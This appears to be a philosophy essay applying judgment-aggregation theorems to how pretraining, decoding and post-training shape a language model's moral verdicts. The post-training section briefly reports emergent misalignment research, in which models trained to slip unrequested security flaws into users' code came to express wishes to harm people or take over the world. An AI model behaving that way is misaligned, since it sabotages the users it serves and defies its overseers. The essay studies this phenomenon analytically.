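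The mixture formula is still a linear pool, but it pools what people are disposed to write, so the formula alone doesn't show that the model aggregates moral judgments. The three judges disagree about whether Anna is to blame, which is the kind of disagreement an aggregation rule is meant to resolve. They have no opinions about whether the next word is "yes", so they don't disagree about it. Someone could use the model to estimate how many people blame Anna and how strongly, and then average those estimates. That person would be aggregating judgments in the full sense, using the model only as a source of estimates.

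If the mixture did track people's beliefs, though, it would be a linear pool of them. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that linear pooling makes sense as a fair procedure for representing a group but not as a way to get at the truth. If every expert on a climate panel is 90% sure of a claim, and each has separate evidence for it, the panel ought to be more than 90% sure, but linear pooling keeps it at 90%. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, which Dietrich and List recommend for such cases, gives about 99.9% for three experts with no shared background information. A defender of the reply therefore has to argue that the mixture represents the authors fairly, not that it is the best estimate, given their combined knowledge, of whether Anna is to blame.

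### Weights that nobody chose

Fair representation might mean equal weights, and Dietrich and List mention this as a possible requirement of the procedural approach. Training text doesn't provide equal weights, as *Jackpot!* acknowledges. Suppose one of Anna's judges writes ten posts about the case while the others write one each. The pooled probabilities then depend mostly on which judge it is:

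| Who writes ten posts | p: she broke a promise | q: her absence was avoidable | p and q: she is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 11/12 | 11/12 | 10/12 |
| Person 2 | 11/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Person 3 | 2/12 | 11/12 | 1/12 |

Every row is coherent, but the rule behind them isn't anonymous. If persons 1 and 2 swapped opinions and kept their writing habits, the probability that Anna is to blame would fall from 10/12 to 1/12. This is a good objection to the result, but it does little to show that no aggregation has taken place. An aggregation rule can count votes unequally, as shareholders' meetings do, or follow one person's judgment, as a dictatorship does.

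A more serious problem for the reply is that linear pooling requires weights that don't vary with the question or with what people think, and how much people write depends on both. Suppose that anyone who blames Anna is angry enough to post three times, and everyone else posts once. With the original three judges, p gets 4/5. If person 2 then decides that Anna could have come after all, and so starts to blame her, p rises to 6/7, although nobody has changed their mind about the promise. This violates propositionwise independence, so the rule can't be linear pooling.

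The question can also affect who writes. Dietrich and List consider giving experts more weight on their own subjects, and warn that the group's probabilities may then be incoherent. The same can happen when people write more about some subjects than others. Suppose person 3 writes eight of every ten posts about whether Anna made a promise, person 1 writes eight of every ten about whether she is to blame, and the other two people split the remaining posts on each question evenly. Then 2/10 of the posts on the first question accept p, and 8/10 of the posts on the second accept "p and q". A model that matched both frequencies would assign a much higher probability to Anna having broken a promise and been able to come than to her having broken a promise. Coherence is thus guaranteed within one conversation, where an ideal predictor carries its weights from one answer to the next, but not between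 answers to prompts that suggest different authors.

### A committee whose members change with the prompt

Prompts also change the weights directly. Suppose the text so far shows that the speaker accepts p. Person 3 drops out, persons 1 and 2 get a weight of 1/2 each, and the probability of "p and q" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the text shows that the speaker rejects p, only person 3 remains and the probability falls to zero. There seems to be no single group whose opinions are being pooled, since the membership depends on what the user types.

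Reweighting doesn't by itself show that there is no group, because an ordinary group's weights can shift too. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Their opinions about today's race start with equal weight. Then they learn that Sugar did win. According to a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew attribute to Raiffa, if the group updates its pooled probabilities on this news, each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that member had given the news. Daniel's weight goes up, which Elkin and Pettigrew find sensible because his track record is now better. The move from 1/3 to 1/2 in Anna's case follows the same formula.

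Daniel gains weight because he was right about the race, but person 3 loses weight because someone else is speaking, which is no evidence that person 3 was wrong. Suppose instead that the three judges wanted to know whether Anna would be to blame if "I'll help if I can" did count as a promise. Person 3 would still be counted and would now say yes, having already thought that Anna could have come. Person 1 would still say yes and person 2 no, so the average would be 2/3. The model's 1/2 is the probability that someone who already believes Anna promised would say she is to blame.

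If person 3 leaves even a 1% chance that Anna promised, pooling before updating on p gives about 0.50, while updating before pooling gives 0.67. A group that pooled first would therefore get nearly the same number as the model, but it would have to justify this by saying that person 3 had turned out to be a poor judge. A theorem by Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew also cite, shows that the order of pooling and updating is irrelevant for all possible opinions only if the linear pool is dictatorial, meaning that it gives all the weight to one person.

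Many prompts don't allow even that justification for reweighting the voices. Telling the model that the speaker has three small children, writes for a tabloid or died in 1850 changes how much weight each voice gets, although none of these facts bears on whether Anna promised anything. A committee doesn't exclude members because of irrelevant details in the question it is asked.

A defender of the reply could say that there is one enormous distribution over voices and their judgments, and that each prompt covers only part of it. That may be a fair description of an ideal predictor. But the distribution by itself doesn't determine which prompt addresses the whole group, so someone would have to choose one to find the collective view of Anna. Even the bare question gives more weight to the sort of people whose writing appears near such questions.

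### Exaggeration and extra lots

Moving from yes-or-no judgments to probabilities removes one impossibility but not all of them. Dietrich and List prove in their 2023 paper that, for any list of propositions rich enough for the linear pooling result, no rule for pooling probabilities can at once avoid dictatorship, adopt any probabilities that all members share, and be immune to manipulation. They define manipulation without reference to anyone's desires. A member can manipulate the group's probability for a proposition if it differs from their own and they can move it toward their own by reporting probabilities they don't hold.

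An average is easy to manipulate in this sense. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 that Anna is to blame, so the group's probability is 0.4. If the first person pretends to be certain, the average rises to 0.53, closer to the 0.6 they believe. The proof shows that any rule nobody can manipulate satisfies propositionwise independence. If such a rule also respects consensus, it must be a linear pool, and the only linear pools nobody can manipulate are dictatorships.

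For an isolated question, a group with an odd number of members can avoid the problem by adopting the median probability, which a member can't pull closer to their own view by exaggerating. For connected questions, the medians can be incoherent. In Anna's case they are 1 for p, 1 for q and 0 for "p and q", the same as the majority's row.

This is consistent with Gibbard's result that random dictatorship is strategyproof, even though the lottery and the average produce the same numbers. The two results concern different things a person might want to influence. Someone can move the average by exaggerating, but they gain nothing by exaggerating in a lottery, because if they are drawn, the group adopts an opinion more extreme than their own. In the original example, neither rule can be manipulated, since all three judges are already certain and have no room to exaggerate.

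People often sound more certain in writing than they are, and a model trained on their text will predict that certainty. Few of them do this to influence a model. Dietrich and List note that an opportunity to manipulate leads to manipulation only if people know enough about others' opinions, can work out what to report, and want to do it. Anyone who wants to sway a pretrained model can also use the simpler method of publishing more text. Neither theorem covers this, because the first gives each person one set of probabilities to report and the second gives each person a fixed chance of selection. When Minder and colleagues inserted moral reflections into their pretraining text, they gave the views in those reflections more chances of selection without misreporting anyone's opinion.

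Whether exaggeration counts as manipulation depends on how we read the model's distribution. If the distribution is the group's opinion, exaggerated text distorts it. If it is a forecast of what people write, the model should predict exaggerated text too, and correcting for the exaggeration would make its predictions worse.

### What each side has to concede

Defenders of the objection can no longer argue that a model has aggregated nothing just because it outputs only a distribution. Groups can hold probabilities, and there are rules for forming them and theorems that limit those rules. Defenders can still make the narrower argument that these particular probabilities are about what someone will write, and that nobody has adopted them on a group's behalf. But they also have to accept that the weights in the mixture are open to objection even if it never produces a single answer about Anna.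 People who rarely write, or whose views appear mostly in text that developers filter out, have a complaint about how their views are weighted.

Anyone who says that a distribution over voices is already a collective judgment, because it averages probabilities, can't infer from this that it faces the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit's theorem limits rules that return yes-or-no judgments, and an average of coherent probabilities with fixed weights is always coherent. Sharing a formula with such an average is also not enough to make the distribution a collective opinion. Defenders of this view have to identify a group whose membership doesn't change with the prompt, and explain why the frequency of a sentence should count as the group's confidence in what the sentence asserts. Reading the distribution as a lottery over voices avoids the second requirement, since a lottery doesn't need group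 confidence. But it does need a draw that someone treats as the group's decision, so this reading applies only once a user or developer takes one sampled answer as the answer.

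## Does producing an answer turn the distribution into a verdict?

A user who asks whether Anna is to blame sees one reply, not a distribution over voices. Decoding produces that reply, so if pretraining doesn't form a collective verdict, decoding is the next step that might.

Suppose the three judgment sets about Anna have unequal weights in the model's mixture, so that there are no ties:

| | Weight | p: she broke a promise | q: her absence was avoidable | p and q: she is to blame |
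|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.40 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | 0.35 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | 0.25 | no | yes | no |
| Probability of "yes" | | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Suppose also that the model is an ideal mixture. Each voice has fixed answers, "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies, and the model tracks the voice perfectly within a conversation but starts each new conversation with the weights in the table. No real model meets these conditions, but the example shows what decoding does when prediction is perfect.

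### One conversation or three

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option. If the user asks the three questions in separate conversations, the model answers "yes" on the promise, "yes" on whether Anna's absence was avoidable, and "no" on blame, which are the same inconsistent answers as in the majority's row.

In a single conversation, the model conditions each answer on the ones before it. Suppose the user asks about the promise first. The model answers "yes", which has probability 0.75 and rules out person 3. Person 1 now has 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, of the remaining weight, so the model also answers "yes" on avoidability. That leaves only person 1, so the model blames Anna.

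If the user starts with blame, the answer is "no", with probability 0.60, which rules out person 1. Person 2 has 0.58 of the remaining weight, so the model next answers that Anna did break a promise. That leaves only person 2, who thinks she couldn't have come, so the three answers are no, yes, no. In both conversations, the answers are consistent and match one person's full set of judgments. But with the same weights and no randomness, the model answers in one conversation that Anna is to blame and in the other that she is not.

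Ordinary sampling in a single conversation works like a random dictatorship, in which one person is drawn by lot and that person's answers are used. The model gives person 1's set of answers 40% of the time, person 2's 35% and person 3's 25%, whatever the order of the questions. In separate conversations, each question gets its own draw, so the three answers can come from different people. They are inconsistent just under half the time, much as with the model that forgot who was speaking. This model is perfect, though, and mixes people's answers only because nothing connects one conversation to the next. About 5% of the time the user gets three "no"s, a consistent view that none of the three people holds.

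### When the order of the questions matters

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, working paper 2002, journal article 2004) studies individuals and groups that consider connected propositions one at a time. List calls this process path-dependent if the order affects the outcome. In his model, the agent has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the answer it would give if it considered that proposition alone. It gives that answer unless its earlier decisions already imply one, which it then accepts.

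In one of List's examples, three ministers agree that the government can increase spending on any two of education, health care and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three. Each wants to increase a different two, and none wants higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject a tax increase, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to refuse it for defence, although two of the three support it. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and then have to raise taxes, which all of them oppose.

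List proves that the order can reverse the answer to some question if and only if the initial dispositions are inconsistent. He also proves that if the process has to settle every proposition, any way of forming the group's dispositions that counts all members equally will make the answers depend on the order for at least one combination of opinions.

List doesn't discuss language models, so applying his model to greedy decoding is an inference. The fit looks good at first. The answers from separate conversations play the part of the initial dispositions, they are inconsistent, and the order of the questions reverses the answer on blame. However, if List's agent decides by weighted majority, the two procedures give the same result in only three of the six possible orders:

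| Order of the questions | Greedy decoding in one conversation | List's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| promise, avoidable, blame | person 1's set | person 1's set |
| avoidable, promise, blame | person 1's set | person 1's set |
| promise, blame, avoidable | person 1's set | person 2's set |
| avoidable, blame, promise | person 1's set | person 3's set |
| blame, promise, avoidable | person 2's set | person 2's set |
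| blame, avoidable, promise | person 2's set | person 3's set |

They differ because earlier decisions affect List's agent only through what they logically imply. After a "yes" on the promise, his group still has a 60% majority against blaming Anna. In the model, the same "yes" removes person 3 from the mixture, and most of the remaining weight is on people who blame her. An ideal model therefore avoids the ministers' worst outcome, because it can't give a set of answers that no one in the mixture holds.

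It also makes the model sensitive to order in cases where List's procedure isn't. If we add a fourth voice, which holds that Anna neither broke a promise nor could have come, and the four weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.30, greedy decoding in separate conversations now gives consistent answers: she broke a promise (0.55), she couldn't have come (0.55), and she isn't to blame (0.70). List's procedure would give these answers whatever the order of the questions. In a single conversation, the model never gives all three. It answers "yes" to every question if the user starts with the promise, and "no" to every question if the user starts with either of the others.

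As List points out, path-dependence gives power to whoever sets the order. On a committee this is usually the chair, but in a chat it is the user, who can get the original three-voice model to blame Anna by asking about the promise first. The model also sets an order when it writes a longer reply. A reply that discusses the promise and the babysitter before reaching a judgment follows the path that ends in blame, while one that opens with the judgment and then gives reasons follows the path that clears her.

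Changing the majority threshold doesn't remove the problem. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, study groups that accept a proposition if it gets a set number of votes, which may differ between propositions. They show that when a group decides propositions in sequence, the outcome is independent of the order only if the same thresholds would give rational results without a sequence.

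### Temperature and repeated samples

Temperature, T, sets how strongly the decoder favors probable options, which allows a range of settings between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as T approaches zero the decoder becomes greedy. At T = 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.75 to 0.90 on the promise and falls from 0.40 to 0.31 on blame.

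Lowering the temperature makes the answers less random, but it also makes their order matter again. At T = 1, the model outputs that Anna is to blame in 40% of conversations, regardless of the order. At T = 0.5, it does so in 51% of conversations that start with the promise and 31% of those that start with blame. The decoder sharpens the probabilities one answer at a time, which favors whichever majority comes up first over the later ones. Lowering the temperature also reduces the share of minority views. Person 3's set, which has a weight of 0.25, comes up in only 10% of the conversations that start with the promise.

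A developer can also have the model answer a question many times and return the most common answer. This is an explicit vote among samples rather than people. If the developer does this separately for each question, the winning answers approach those of greedy decoding as the number of samples grows. The combination yes, yes, no comes up 29% of the time with one sample per question, 47% with five, and about 98% with 101. In this example, taking more samples makes the model's answers more stable, but it also makes this inconsistent combination more likely.

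Sampling whole conversations avoids the inconsistency, but the developer then has to choose what to count, and the verdict depends on that choice. Out of a thousand conversations that cover all three questions, about 400 contain person 1's set of answers, 350 person 2's and 250 person 3's. Anna is to blame if the most common set wins, but the same conversations clear her by about 600 to 400 if the developer counts only the answers about blame.

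Counting whole sets of answers also makes the result depend on which other questions are on the list. Suppose the developer adds the question of whether Anna should have telephoned, which splits the 400 conversations with person 1's answers into two groups of 200 but doesn't split the 350 with person 2's. The most common set is now person 2's, which clears Anna, even though the answers about the promise and the babysitter haven't changed in any conversation.

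Even on a single question, the most probable token may not match the majority view if replies other than "yes" and "no" are possible, because voices that agree can begin with different words. Suppose that all the voices that blame Anna begin with "Yes", for a total of 0.40, while the others begin with "No" (0.30), "Not" (0.20) or "I" (0.10). Greedy decoding begins with "Yes", although 60% of the weight is on voices that don't blame her.

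### Turning degrees of belief into beliefs

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, give a reason to doubt that replacing greedy decoding with a better rule would fix the inconsistency across separate conversations. They ask how an agent's degrees of belief could determine what it believes outright, and call a rule for doing this a belief-binarization rule. The obvious rule is to believe whatever has a high enough probability, but this leads to the lottery paradox. Someone who follows the rule will believe of each ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one of them will win.

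Dietrich and List start from four conditions on a rule for turning probabilities into beliefs, three of them familiar from judgment aggregation. The rule must work for every coherent assignment of probabilities (universal domain), return consistent and complete beliefs, and make the belief in each proposition depend only on its probability (propositionwise independence). The fourth is certainty preservation: if every proposition has a probability of 0 or 1, the agent believes exactly those with probability 1.

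No rule meets all four conditions if the list is closed under "not", "and" and "or" and goes beyond a single uncertain proposition and its negation. The result also holds for many shorter lists, but not for the three questions about Anna. On those three, the rule that presumes her innocent, by answering "yes" only at probability 1, meets all four conditions. Adding "p or q" to the list makes that rule inconsistent, as before, and then no rule meets all four.

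The proof turns a binarization rule into a voting rule. If every member of a group has a consistent and complete judgment set, the shares of members who accept each proposition are coherent probabilities, so the binarization rule can turn them into yes-or-no answers for the group. If the binarization rule met the four conditions, the resulting voting rule would work for every combination of such judgment sets, always return a consistent and complete set, respect propositionwise independence, and adopt any judgment set that all the members share. By the version of Arrow's theorem for judgment aggregation, only a dictatorship does all of this. But a dictatorship's result depends on which judgment set is the dictator's, and the shares don't contain that information, since they stay the same when two members swap judgment sets. So no binarization rule can meet all four conditions.

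This construction closely resembles what happens when a user puts separate questions to an ideal model. The mixture turns the voices into shares, and the decoder turns the shares into answers. Dietrich and List are writing about beliefs, though, and the link to decoding is an inference. The same inference extends to the other ways of producing answers, which give up different things:

| Way of producing answers | Answers on p, q, "p and q" | What it gives up |
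|---|---|---|
| Greedy, separate conversations | yes, yes, no | consistency |
| Greedy, one conversation | yes, yes, yes or yes, no, no, depending on the order | propositionwise independence |
| Most common whole set | yes, yes, yes | propositionwise independence |
| Answering only above a probability of 2/3 | yes, no answer, no answer | completeness |
| Sampling, one conversation | any one person's set | a single result |
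| Sampling, separate conversations | any combination | a single result and consistency |

Greedy decoding in one conversation violates independence even when the order of the questions is fixed. Suppose the user always asks about the promise first, but the weights change to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The probability that Anna's absence was avoidable is still 0.65. Yet once the model has answered that she broke a promise, person 2 outweighs person 1, and the answer on avoidability changes from "yes" to "no".

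Dietrich and List consider independence the least painful condition to give up, because some propositions are relevant to others. A judge's opinion on blame, for example, can reasonably depend on what she thinks about the promise. But they add that a rule that goes through propositions in sequence is only as defensible as the order it uses, and the order of questions in a chat is often arbitrary.

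A model could instead give up completeness by declining to answer when it is unsure. But Dietrich and List prove that if the other conditions hold and the agent must believe everything that follows from its beliefs, the only rule left is to accept nothing short of certainty.

If the beliefs only have to be consistent, a lower threshold is enough. For the three questions about Anna, the model can accept any proposition with a probability above 2/3. Each of three such propositions has less than a 1/3 chance of being false, so there is some chance that all three are true, which means they can't contradict one another. A model with this threshold would answer that Anna broke a promise and leave the other two questions unanswered. The threshold rises with the number of propositions that can conflict. If a list contains k propositions that are inconsistent together, but would be consistent if any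 one were removed, the threshold that guarantees consistency is (k − 1)/k. For ten such propositions it is 90%, so a model that takes questions on any subject would often have to decline to answer.

### Does randomness help?

Dietrich and List's theorem covers rules that always turn the same probabilities into the same beliefs. Sampling doesn't do this, so the theorem might seem not to apply to it. Dietrich and List later drop this requirement in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs* (2019). They ask only which sets of beliefs are permissible for an agent with given probabilities, and they allow more than one such set.

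Dietrich and List keep universal domain and require every permissible set to be consistent, to include whatever follows from it, and to include everything with probability 1. They also require non-looseness, meaning that a probability below 1 is at least sometimes high enough to oblige the agent to believe something. The impossibility returns if the relation must also be local, meaning that whether the agent must accept a proposition depends only on its probability. They conclude that the impossibility comes from locality, not from the assumption of a single determinate result.

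Dietrich and List describe one relation that permits any complete set of beliefs whose joint probability is above zero. It matches sampling in a single conversation, although this is again an inference, since they don't discuss sampling. The relation is local and its belief sets are consistent, but it fails non-looseness because it never requires the agent to believe a proposition whose probability is below 1. If 99% of the weight belonged to voices that clear Anna, a model that samples would still blame her in one conversation out of a hundred. Sampling therefore avoids the impossibility only by giving up a single stable verdict. If a user repeats the conversation and gets the opposite answer, sampling provides no reason to treat either answer as the group's view.

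### Voices that are unsure

So far each voice has had a definite opinion, but real people are often unsure. In *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, Wang and Kim (2023) study how a group, such as an expert panel, might turn its members' credences, or degrees of belief, into yes-or-no beliefs for the group. They find that if the propositions are sufficiently connected, no rule meets all four of these conditions: it works for every combination of coherent credences, it returns consistent and complete beliefs, it settles each proposition using only the members' credences in that proposition, and it accepts whatever all members are certain of.

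Unlike List and Pettit's theorem, this result doesn't need to assume anonymity or exclude dictators. Letting one person decide doesn't help, because that person's degrees of belief still have to be turned into a yes or a no. The same applies to drawing one voice by lot. If the person drawn is 60% sure that Anna is to blame, that 60% still has to be turned into an answer.

Wang and Kim also consider a group that may leave some questions open but has to accept whatever follows from its beliefs. They show that, under minor further conditions, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which the group believes exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup is certain of. If the rule also has to treat all members alike, the subgroup is everyone.

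A group can pool its members' credences and then convert the result to "yes" or "no", or each member can answer "yes" or "no" first and the group can then aggregate the answers. The two methods can give opposite verdicts. If three people are 90%, 40% and 40% sure that Anna is to blame, the average is about 57%, which gives "yes" at a threshold of one half. If each of them applies that threshold first, the vote is two to one for "no".

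Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, call methods that pool judgments first and apply thresholds afterwards "crispifying" aggregators. In their example, a program combines information from several travel websites to decide whether to recommend a hotel. The user chooses how probable each claim must be before the program accepts it. A pretrained model followed by greedy decoding looks like such a method, although nobody chose its threshold with blame in mind.

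The resemblance is incomplete, because people who sound more certain in writing than they are have binarized their opinions before a model is trained on the text. If the three people above all did this, the model would learn one "yes" and two "no"s, and greedy decoding would produce "no", although their average credence is 57%. In that case, the writers binarize their opinions before the averaging, and the decoder binarizes the result.

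### An impossibility in a different place

As the objection says, an ideal pretrained model can represent all three voices without contradiction. But the impossibility still arises when the model has to produce yes-or-no answers. Anyone who wants such answers to a rich enough list of questions has to choose which condition to give up, and usually does so without noticing, by setting a temperature or opening a new chat.

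This affects what researchers can infer about a model from inconsistent answers. Two people can get different results from the same pretrained model because one asks every question in a single conversation and the other starts a new conversation for each. A researcher who finds that a chatbot contradicts itself about cases like Anna's therefore has to rule out the decoding method before attributing the contradiction to training. The same applies to order effects measured in real models.

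A defender of the objection can also reply that a decoded "yes" is an utterance, not a belief. A novel can contain one character who blames Anna and another who clears her. On this view, the three answers from separate conversations are lines from different characters, so no one has contradicted themselves. Decoding would then no more form a collective verdict than pretraining did.

The reply doesn't affect the mathematics. List observes that attributing attitudes to a group needs no assumptions about group minds, since the group's attitude can be the result of its vote. The theorems on binarization likewise limit any procedure that turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers, whether or not those answers are beliefs. The reply does challenge the reason for wanting the theorems' conditions met. We can reasonably demand consistency from one speaker, or from a court, but not from a collection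 of characters. If the outputs are only lines from different characters, the theorems still hold, but violating their conditions is no longer a failure.

This is harder to maintain when something acts on the answers. Suppose an online forum uses a model to moderate posts, and its software asks in separate conversations whether a post contains a threat, whether it is aimed at another member, and whether it is a threat against another member. The software suspends the user if the first two answers are "yes", and deletes the post if the third is. If the answers are yes, yes and no, it suspends someone for threatening a member but leaves the threat online. The user is suspended whether or not the model believed any of this. Wang and Kim note that a plain yes or no is more practical than a probability when a group's conclusion guides action, as a jury's verdict does.

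When a forum's software acts on a model's output, the output becomes a decision because the people who run the forum set the software up that way. The decision is also a collective verdict if they mean it to represent the judgment of the forum's members or of the people who wrote the training text, but not if they only want an easy way to sort posts.

Decoding always selects tokens, but they can form a sentence that leaves the question of blame open, such as "Most people wouldn't blame her, though many would". With the weights above, that sentence fairly describes the mixture. But an ideal predictor would write it only as often as people do in that context, and most people who discuss Anna give only their own opinion. A developer who wants the model to answer this way regularly has to write a prompt that favors it or train the model further.

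## Does post-training select one voice or build a new one from many?

Post-training teaches a model to answer as the Assistant, the character users talk to in ChatGPT or Claude. If this training determines how the Assistant judges cases like Anna's, it may be the step that produces a verdict. Whether that verdict is collective depends on where the Assistant's judgments come from.

The best-known account is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in a post for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, based on real people, fiction and existing AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. "Refines" could mean that post-training selects an existing character or that it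 creates a new one.

### Training examples as evidence

On this account, you can predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would answer the prompt that way, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, candidate characters gain and lose weight by Bayes' rule, as Daniel and Fang did after the horse race. The more likely a candidate was to write the answer, the more weight it gains.

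Suppose the candidates for the Assistant are Anna's three judges, and the developer trains on replies that comfort users who missed a deadline because a child was ill. The numbers are invented, and each example counts as separate evidence.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Probability of writing such a reply | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
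| Weight after one example | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Weight after two | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Weight after five | 0.001 | 0.977 | 0.022 |

Only person 1 blames Anna, so the probability that the Assistant blames her falls from 0.40 to about 0.001, although no training example mentioned promises or blame.

Real models do show this kind of spillover. Marks and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found when they trained models to put security flaws into code that users had asked for. The models went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviors fit a person from the nineteenth century. The security-flaw case is less clear-cut. Someone who sabotages code unasked may well be malicious, but careless programmers also write a lot of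 insecure code, so the theory could also have explained models that merely became careless.

Inoculation prompting is better evidence. Training on insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. The main difference is what the same code implies about whoever wrote it.

Wang and colleagues, whose work the post describes, found a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. Strengthening the feature increased the misbehavior, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that classifiers that detect emotion from a network's internal activity work as well on pretrained models as on assistants. Post-training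 does add some new features, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would skew the evidence toward reuse.

All this suggests that post-training works with traits the model already represents. The resulting character could still be a new combination of those traits.

### Where the Assistant's verdict could come from

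If training selects an existing character, the Assistant gives that character's verdict. If it selects person 2, the Assistant answers that Anna broke a promise, couldn't have come and isn't to blame. These answers are consistent, and this way of getting from three judgment sets to one is a dictatorship in which the developer chooses whose judgments count. The verdict would be the group's only if the group had agreed to this procedure, as the parties to a dispute can agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling.

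Minder and colleagues instead describe post-training as shaping the Assistant "from fragments of many speakers' personas". The same paper also describes it as eliciting one of the personas the model has learned, so the field hasn't settled on one description. The difference affects how the Assistant judges Anna. Suppose it gets its view of promises from person 2, who thinks she made one, and its view of excuses from person 3, who thinks she could have come. If it draws the obvious conclusion, it blames Anna, although persons 2 and 3 both clear her. If it instead takes person 3's view of the promise and person 2's view of the excuse, it rejects all three propositions, which none of the judges does.

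This looks more like aggregation, because more than one person's opinion goes into the verdict. But the inputs are text fragments rather than judgment sets, and which ones end up in the Assistant depends on post-training examples that may have nothing to do with Anna. Person 1 contributes nothing in either case, and no rule specifies what would happen if person 1 changed their mind.

The fragments that make up a character may also be inconsistent. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two incompatible beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions. If they are right, a character assembled from fragments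 can contradict itself even when no votes have been combined. However, they also explain several other awkward cases by saying that the model simulates the Assistant badly, which makes their theory hard to refute.

A developer can also write down the Assistant's values. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, which Marks and colleagues describe as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant that post-training then draws out. They want some traits that are rare in people and in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. There may be no suitable voice to select for traits like these.

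Social choice theorists call an outcome imposed if the group gets it whatever its members think. Suppose a constitution directly specified person 2's answers to all three questions about Anna. Treated as an aggregation rule, it would satisfy several of List and Pettit's conditions. It works for every combination of opinions, gives nobody's opinion extra weight, and is complete and consistent. It also satisfies propositionwise independence, because its answer on blame doesn't depend on anyone's opinions about anything, including promises. It fails systematicity, since it accepts one proposition and rejects its negation even if the two have equal support. It also fails to preserve consensus, because it would clear Anna even if all three judges blamed her.

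Actual constitutions are only roughly like this. The people who draft one may consult others or vote on it. If they do, they aggregate judgments before training begins, and the theorems apply to that process. A general document is unlikely to settle whether "I'll help if I can" is a promise. The model has to apply words such as "honest" and "fair" to particular cases, and it learned how to use them from the people who wrote its training text.

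### Writing a persona into pretraining

Minder and colleagues tested how much a written constitution can determine. Their pretraining text included moral reflections based on the constitution's principles, and many of the reflections cited its articles. Each reflection followed a special marker that later opens the Assistant's turns in conversation. They then trained the models on 300,000 short conversations in which the replies express the same persona, a step they call persona binding.

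The models were tested on two-choice moral dilemmas that neither stage of training had targeted. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than one never trained on them, and 19 points less often than one trained on them only near the end of pretraining. All three had the same post-training, so the differences come from pretraining. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and less training text, the gaps were only about 2 and 4 points.

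In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the model without them never did. This shows that the Assistant can draw on a persona from pretraining for something that post-training left out. The other model is a fairly easy baseline, though, because it was never trained on the article. The test also measured only whether the models cited the article, not whether they used it to make judgments.

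The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on binding. It appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the persona, not when the same prompts came with their original answers. So the developers set the persona's content, but post-training still had to select it from the many voices the model had learned.

### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the Assistant sits among other characters inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions. For each role that a model played well enough, they averaged its internal activity over the responses to get a point in a high-dimensional space. They then found the directions along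 which these points differ most.

The main direction is very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and hermits are near one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the Assistant is 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, it is nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the closer end. The roles most similar to the Assistant include generalist, interpreter and synthesizer.

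The researchers also found a closely related direction, the Assistant axis, by subtracting the average of the roles from the Assistant. When they pushed pretrained models along it, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. They conclude that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and is an "amalgamation" of many archetypes.

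The evidence is good for inheritance but weaker for amalgamation. An average of many roles would fall near the middle of most directions, but so would a single bland consultant. The directions also describe occupations and styles, so two consultants who are similar on them can still disagree about Anna. The study does make it unlikely that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing.

### How to tell the accounts apart

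The accounts predict different results from changing the training text and repeating the training. Nobody seems to have run this test on connected moral judgments, but it seems feasible, given the small models that Minder and colleagues trained.

| Origin of the verdict | What should change the Assistant's verdict on Anna | What its set of answers should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting one voice | Editing what that kind of author wrote about such cases | A set that some kind of author holds |
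| Assembling fragments | Editing text by several kinds of author, each on a different question | Possibly a set that no author holds |
| Writing the values down | Editing the document | Whatever follows from the document, even if all the authors disagree |

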